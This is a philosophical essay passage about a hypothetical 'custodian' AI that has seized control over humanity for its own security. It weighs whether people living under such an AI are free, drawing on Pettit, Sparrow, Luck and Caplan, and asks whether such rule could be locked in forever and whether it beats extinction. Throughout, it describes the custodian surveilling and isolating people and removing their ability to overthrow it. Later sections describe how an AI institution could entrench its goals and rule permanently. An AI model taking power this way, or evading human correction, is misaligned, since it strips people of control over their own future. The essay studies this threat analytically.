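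Besides restricting movement, the authorities in Xinjiang were trying to change people's religion and culture, and they detained a substantial proportion of the Uyghur population. As a result, nobody can say how much of the damage came from checkpoints and how much from fear of the camps. OHCHR had little official information from after 2019, so its account may not describe life there today.

A custodian with no opinion about Islam might still object to a pilgrimage, because pilgrimages connect believers from several counties who would otherwise remain strangers. It could end the pilgrimage while leaving every prayer legal. It would have no reason to ban a language or remove a shrine, and it could monitor families with sensors instead of sending officials to live with them.

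### Whether a village could be enough

Most people in history lived in small communities and rarely travelled far, and they still had festivals, feuds, love affairs and music. Some people prefer such a life even when they have alternatives. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has a single village of about 250 people and is more than 2,000 kilometres from the nearest inhabited place. A volcanic eruption forced everyone to move to Britain in 1961, and most of them chose to go home two years later.

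A custodian could make village life much richer than it has ever been. It could give every settlement workshops, sports grounds, good doctors and all the world's existing books and films. People with no need to earn a living could spend years learning to build boats or bringing up children. A settlement of 10,000 could support a football league, several theatre companies and a lively local press. A small city can also produce great art, as Florence did in Michelangelo's time with well under 100,000 people.

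But the islanders of Tristan had chosen their isolation, and any of them could leave on a ship. Florence exchanged artists, money and ideas with the rest of Europe. So neither shows what would happen to a community that can't bring in newcomers or new ideas. A settlement cut off for centuries might develop art unlike anyone else's, but it might also repeat itself, because no outsiders would be there to surprise its artists.

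People would also lose projects that no village can carry out alone. Health workers in dozens of countries eradicated smallpox by sharing vaccines and reports of outbreaks, and astronomers on different continents have to combine their telescopes to photograph a black hole. A custodian could do such work faster and better. For a disease, that may be what matters most, since a child protected from smallpox is no worse off because a machine made the vaccine. Better results would make up for less of the loss in a religion, a scientific field or a national theatre, because people also value taking part.

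Politics is the hardest part of community life to replace. A settlement might run its own school and choose its festival dates, but it could not alone change the rules that mattered most, such as who could leave and how many people could meet, because those would apply to everyone. The custodian could ask every person what they wanted and follow the majority where that was safe, which might give many people more influence than they have now. But the custodian would choose the questions, and people often discover what they want from their rulers by arguing with strangers who live under the same rules. If 800,000 settlements all disliked the same rule, the people in each might think theirs was the only one that did.

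## Whether freedom that depends on permission is freedom

Suppose a custodian AI concluded that people could no longer hurt it, and lifted every restriction. Separated friends could visit each other, the orchestra could play symphonies again, and the microphones would be off. But the custodian would keep its machines and its lead over people, so it could bring the restrictions back whenever it chose. Some political philosophers would call these people free because nobody is interfering with them. Others would say they can't be free while the custodian can interfere at will.

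### The slaves with a kind master

An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard example of slaves with a well-meaning master. The law lets him treat them more or less as he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and some people find that very hard to accept.

Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the view that freedom means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one, which he sets out in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). In an earlier book, he wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they judge those interests themselves. A master who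 never strikes his slaves therefore still dominates them, because he can interfere with them arbitrarily. A tax can leave citizens free if they can effectively contest it.

Even a custodian that had lifted all its rules would meet every part of this definition, because it could still stop any journey or meeting and nobody could make it give a reason.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to an AI that genuinely wishes people well, which is a much more favourable case than a custodian. Such an AI might interfere only when it was good for people, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but argues that power is compatible with freedom only if people who reject the ruler's reasons can stop the ruler. People can overthrow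 a government as a last resort, which they could not do to a superintelligence.

The AI's designers might also guarantee that it would never want to act against people. Sparrow answers that it still could if it wanted to, so people would remain at its mercy. Only an AI that was unable to want this would leave them free, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a real agent. The second doubt is the weakest part of the argument, because most people are unable to want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. But this weakness hardly matters for a custodian AI, because nobody successfully designed its motives.

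Pettit's rough test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. For example, a physicist might not begin a 20-year experiment if the custodian could close the laboratory in year 19. She would then lose the experiment even if the custodian would have let her finish it.

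### Why a safe custodian must dominate

Sparrow holds that people are free only if they can overthrow their ruler when all else fails. A custodian's security policy exists to take that ability away. So even if a perfectly safe custodian never interfered with people, it would still dominate them.

The two kinds of freedom could therefore move in opposite directions. As a custodian grew stronger, it could safely lift more of its rules, so people would face less interference. But they would also be less able to resist if it reimposed those rules.

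Domination comes in degrees, however. If several AIs ruled together, they might agree on a charter of human freedoms and let people appeal to the other rulers if they thought one had broken it. A ruler that expected to lose territory for breaking the charter could no longer interfere entirely as it pleased. But people would depend on the other rulers to enforce the charter and could not make them do so. They would be less dominated but still unfree, like slaves whose master needs a neighbour's consent before he can whip them.

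### Whether domination by a good ruler would be bad

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as three premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, understood as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God could also interfere with anyone at will, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. By the same reasoning, people should want God not to exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, must reject one of the premises.

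Luck rejects the first premise. The third could be rejected on the grounds that a perfectly good being dominates nobody, but Luck finds that Sparrow's reasons apply to God just as well. Suppose humanity grows rich and fearful with an AI's help, and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. Luck thinks an AI that could step in would be better than one that could never act against human wishes, even though the first dominates people. On this view, people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. Luck compares this power to the power parents have over their children, without claiming that adults are as vulnerable as children.

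Luck therefore agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would take away some freedom, but disputes how much freedom is worth wanting. The comparison with God won't persuade people who would rather God did not exist, because they can accept all three premises. The alien example doesn't depend on God, but it shows only that some power to stop people can be worth having, not that one unaccountable ruler should hold it.

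In any case, the reply hardly helps to defend a custodian. Luck defends only a ruler that would leave people as free as possible and interfere only when it was right to, and is not confident that even a friendly AI would qualify. A custodian restricts people for its own safety. It would stop plotters who were about to release a plague, and most people would be glad, but it would be just as ready to stop a group that had found a peaceful way to set humanity free.

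### Counting the restrictions

If freedom is the absence of interference, how free people are depends largely on the number and importance of the rules. A ban on AI chips takes away something few people want to own, while isolation in groups of 150 cuts each person off from nearly everyone they might have befriended or married.

| Custodian | If freedom is non-interference | If freedom is non-domination |
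|---|---|---|
| Isolates people in groups of 150 | Very little freedom | Unfree |
| Watches everyone but bans only AI research | Considerable freedom | Unfree |
| Has lifted every rule but could restore them | Almost complete freedom, if it is unlikely to restore them | Unfree |
| Must answer to other AIs that people can appeal to | Depends on the rules | Less dominated, but still not free |

Pettit's account explains what people would still lack if the custodian removed every rule, but it is less useful for choosing between custodians. Someone who accepts the account can still prefer a loose custodian to a strict one because it lets people see their friends.

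Defenders of non-interference also have an answer to the example of the kind master. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes the philosopher Ian Carter, who argues that dominated people are less free because, other things being equal, they are always more likely to suffer interference. According to *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), Carter and Matthew Kramer question whether Pettit has identified any harm that a non-interference view can't explain equally well.

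Suppose a custodian has lifted its rules but has a 1% chance each year of restoring them for good. Someone with 50 years left to live has about a 40% chance of seeing the rules return, and can expect about 39 free years. If the yearly chance is one in a million, that person loses only about 11 hours of freedom on average. Carter's reasoning implies that the custodian in this second case takes away almost no freedom. On Pettit's account, its subjects are still unfree, because they depend entirely on its goodwill.

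The more convincing answer depends on whether a power that is never used can wrong the people who live under it. They seem to have lost nothing if all that matters is how their lives go, but they have lost a great deal if their standing matters too, since they live as they do only because something else allows it. In practice the two answers would be closer, because people under a custodian could not find out whether the yearly chance of it using that power was one in a million or one in ten. They would have to plan their lives without knowing, as the physicist does.

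### How human tyrannies have ended

People have often lived at a ruler's mercy, but the rulers did not last. George Orwell's *1984* lists four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it allows a strong and discontented middle group to form, or it loses the confidence to rule. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this list in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) and argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer than they did.

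Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were very secure even while millions of their people starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Caplan thinks such leaders lost faith in the system mainly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A government could keep this knowledge from its future leaders by cutting off the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely.

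Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He put the chance at 25% if the number of countries fell to one. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers truly perpetual totalitarianism much less likely than 5% (*Risks of stable totalitarianism*). Caplan was writing about human rulers, and thought it highly implausible that whoever first made an AI breakthrough could keep it to themselves long enough to subjugate everyone else, an obstacle that a custodian would already have overcome.

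A custodian AI would also have ruled out most of the ways of losing power that Orwell lists. It has no foreign enemies on Earth, its machines don't form a discontented middle class, and its police can deal with a revolt. It doesn't grow old either, although this may matter less than Caplan's history suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

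### Whether a custodian could keep the same goals forever

The remaining way out is for the custodian to change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AIs could prevent even this, and could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, plausibly trillions.

The easiest part is storing the goals without error. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, and the institution goes by the majority. The chance of a wrong answer is about one in 3,400 with three copies, about one in 100,000 with five, and less than one in two billion with eleven. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect against local disasters.

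Ensuring that the AIs keep acting on those goals as they learn is harder. Whenever the institution faced an unfamiliar decision, it could run an unaltered copy of an original AI and ask what the copy would do. It could also reset its workers often, test them in simulated crises and have them watch each other. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technological progress. The main outside threat would be an alien civilisation, which the institution would probably not meet for billions of years.

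Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about keeping an AI's goals fixed than about the rest of their argument. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that someone has learned how to give an AI chosen goals. A custodian exists because its human builders failed to do that, and it might have the same trouble with its successors. It could avoid building any, but if several AIs ruled, those that refused to improve might fall behind.

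People would have mixed feelings about a custodian that could change. Its goals might drift towards respect for human freedom, or it might lose the faint concern that was keeping people alive. The same methods would preserve both its rule and its reason for sparing people, so a failure that weakened its rule could also put their lives at risk.

### Whether permanent rule means permanent restrictions

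A custodian could rule forever and still relax its rules as its lead grew. According to Finnveden and colleagues, an institution that already dominated the world would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space it didn't control. It probably wouldn't need to censor ideas. If that is right, people under a mature custodian might speak, meet and travel freely anywhere on Earth. Even the ban on leaving would become unnecessary once the custodian controlled all reachable space.

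The methods that keep a custodian's goals stable could also keep it cautious. For example, it might consult an unaltered copy of its younger self, formed when people were still dangerous. Even when told that the danger had passed, the copy might require far more proof than an AI that had lived safely beside people for 1,000 years.

A custodian might instead make its generosity permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AIs built to enforce an agreement could solve commitment problems between governments. Humanity can't credibly promise never to build a rival AI, but a custodian could build guardians whose only goal was to protect people's freedoms, and arm them well enough to resist the custodian itself. Because it could no longer restrict people later, it would probably do this only if it felt very safe or had something to gain. The risk of future interference would fall sharply, but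 people would escape some of the domination only if they had a say in what the guardians protected and could call on them for help.

Loosening the rules matters far more if freedom means having few restrictions than if it means not depending on anyone's permission. Suppose a custodian imposed strict rules for 200 years and then ruled loosely for a billion. The strict period would be about one five-millionth of the whole, so someone who counts restrictions across all of history would give it little weight, even though about eight generations would have spent their lives under those rules. Sparrow would still consider people dominated throughout the loose period.

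### Restricted survival or extinction

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord adds that such a state doesn't have to last for millions of years. It was a dark age only if humanity still has all its chances of success when it ends. A custodian that had taken the stars for itself would have removed most of humanity's potential, however kindly it treated people, so its rule would not count as a dark age even if it later lifted every restriction on Earth.

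Derek Parfit's argument about nuclear war helps explain this view. According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because killing the last 1% would destroy humanity's future. Under a permanent custodian, survivors could not build most of that future. If a future's value depends on the resources people have to build it with, life on a preserved Earth would be worth less than a billionth of what humanity could have had, and restricted survival would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

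Whether life under a custodian would be better than extinction depends on how good people's lives would be. If 8 billion people were alive at any time and each lived for 80 years, 10¹⁷ people would live over the next billion years. If their lives were good, that would be an immense amount of happiness, whatever else humanity had lost. But if their lives contained more suffering than happiness, every new generation would make things worse, and extinction would be better. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but he has in mind Orwell's world of fear and torment. A custodian whose only goal was its own safety would have no use for torment. Evidence from lockdowns and small communities also suggests that most people could live well under moderate limits, though it is much less informative about the harshest ones.

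People who value freedom as non-interference should rank life under a loose custodian far above extinction, and might rank life under the strictest kind below it. It seems that people who value freedom as non-domination should rank every custodian equally low, but that doesn't mean people would be better off dead, since the dead have neither kind of freedom. Sparrow allows that some circumstances might justify agreeing to become an AI's pet. Many enslaved people had a reason to endure slavery because they hoped their children or grandchildren would be free, but people under a permanent custodian would not have that reason.

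Unlike extinction, custody might not be permanent. By Ord's standard, even a one-in-a-million chance of humanity eventually regaining its whole future would be worth 1,000 times as much as a billionth of that future. Someone who accepts this standard should prefer survival to extinction mainly because the custodian might one day lose control, which its restrictions are meant to prevent.
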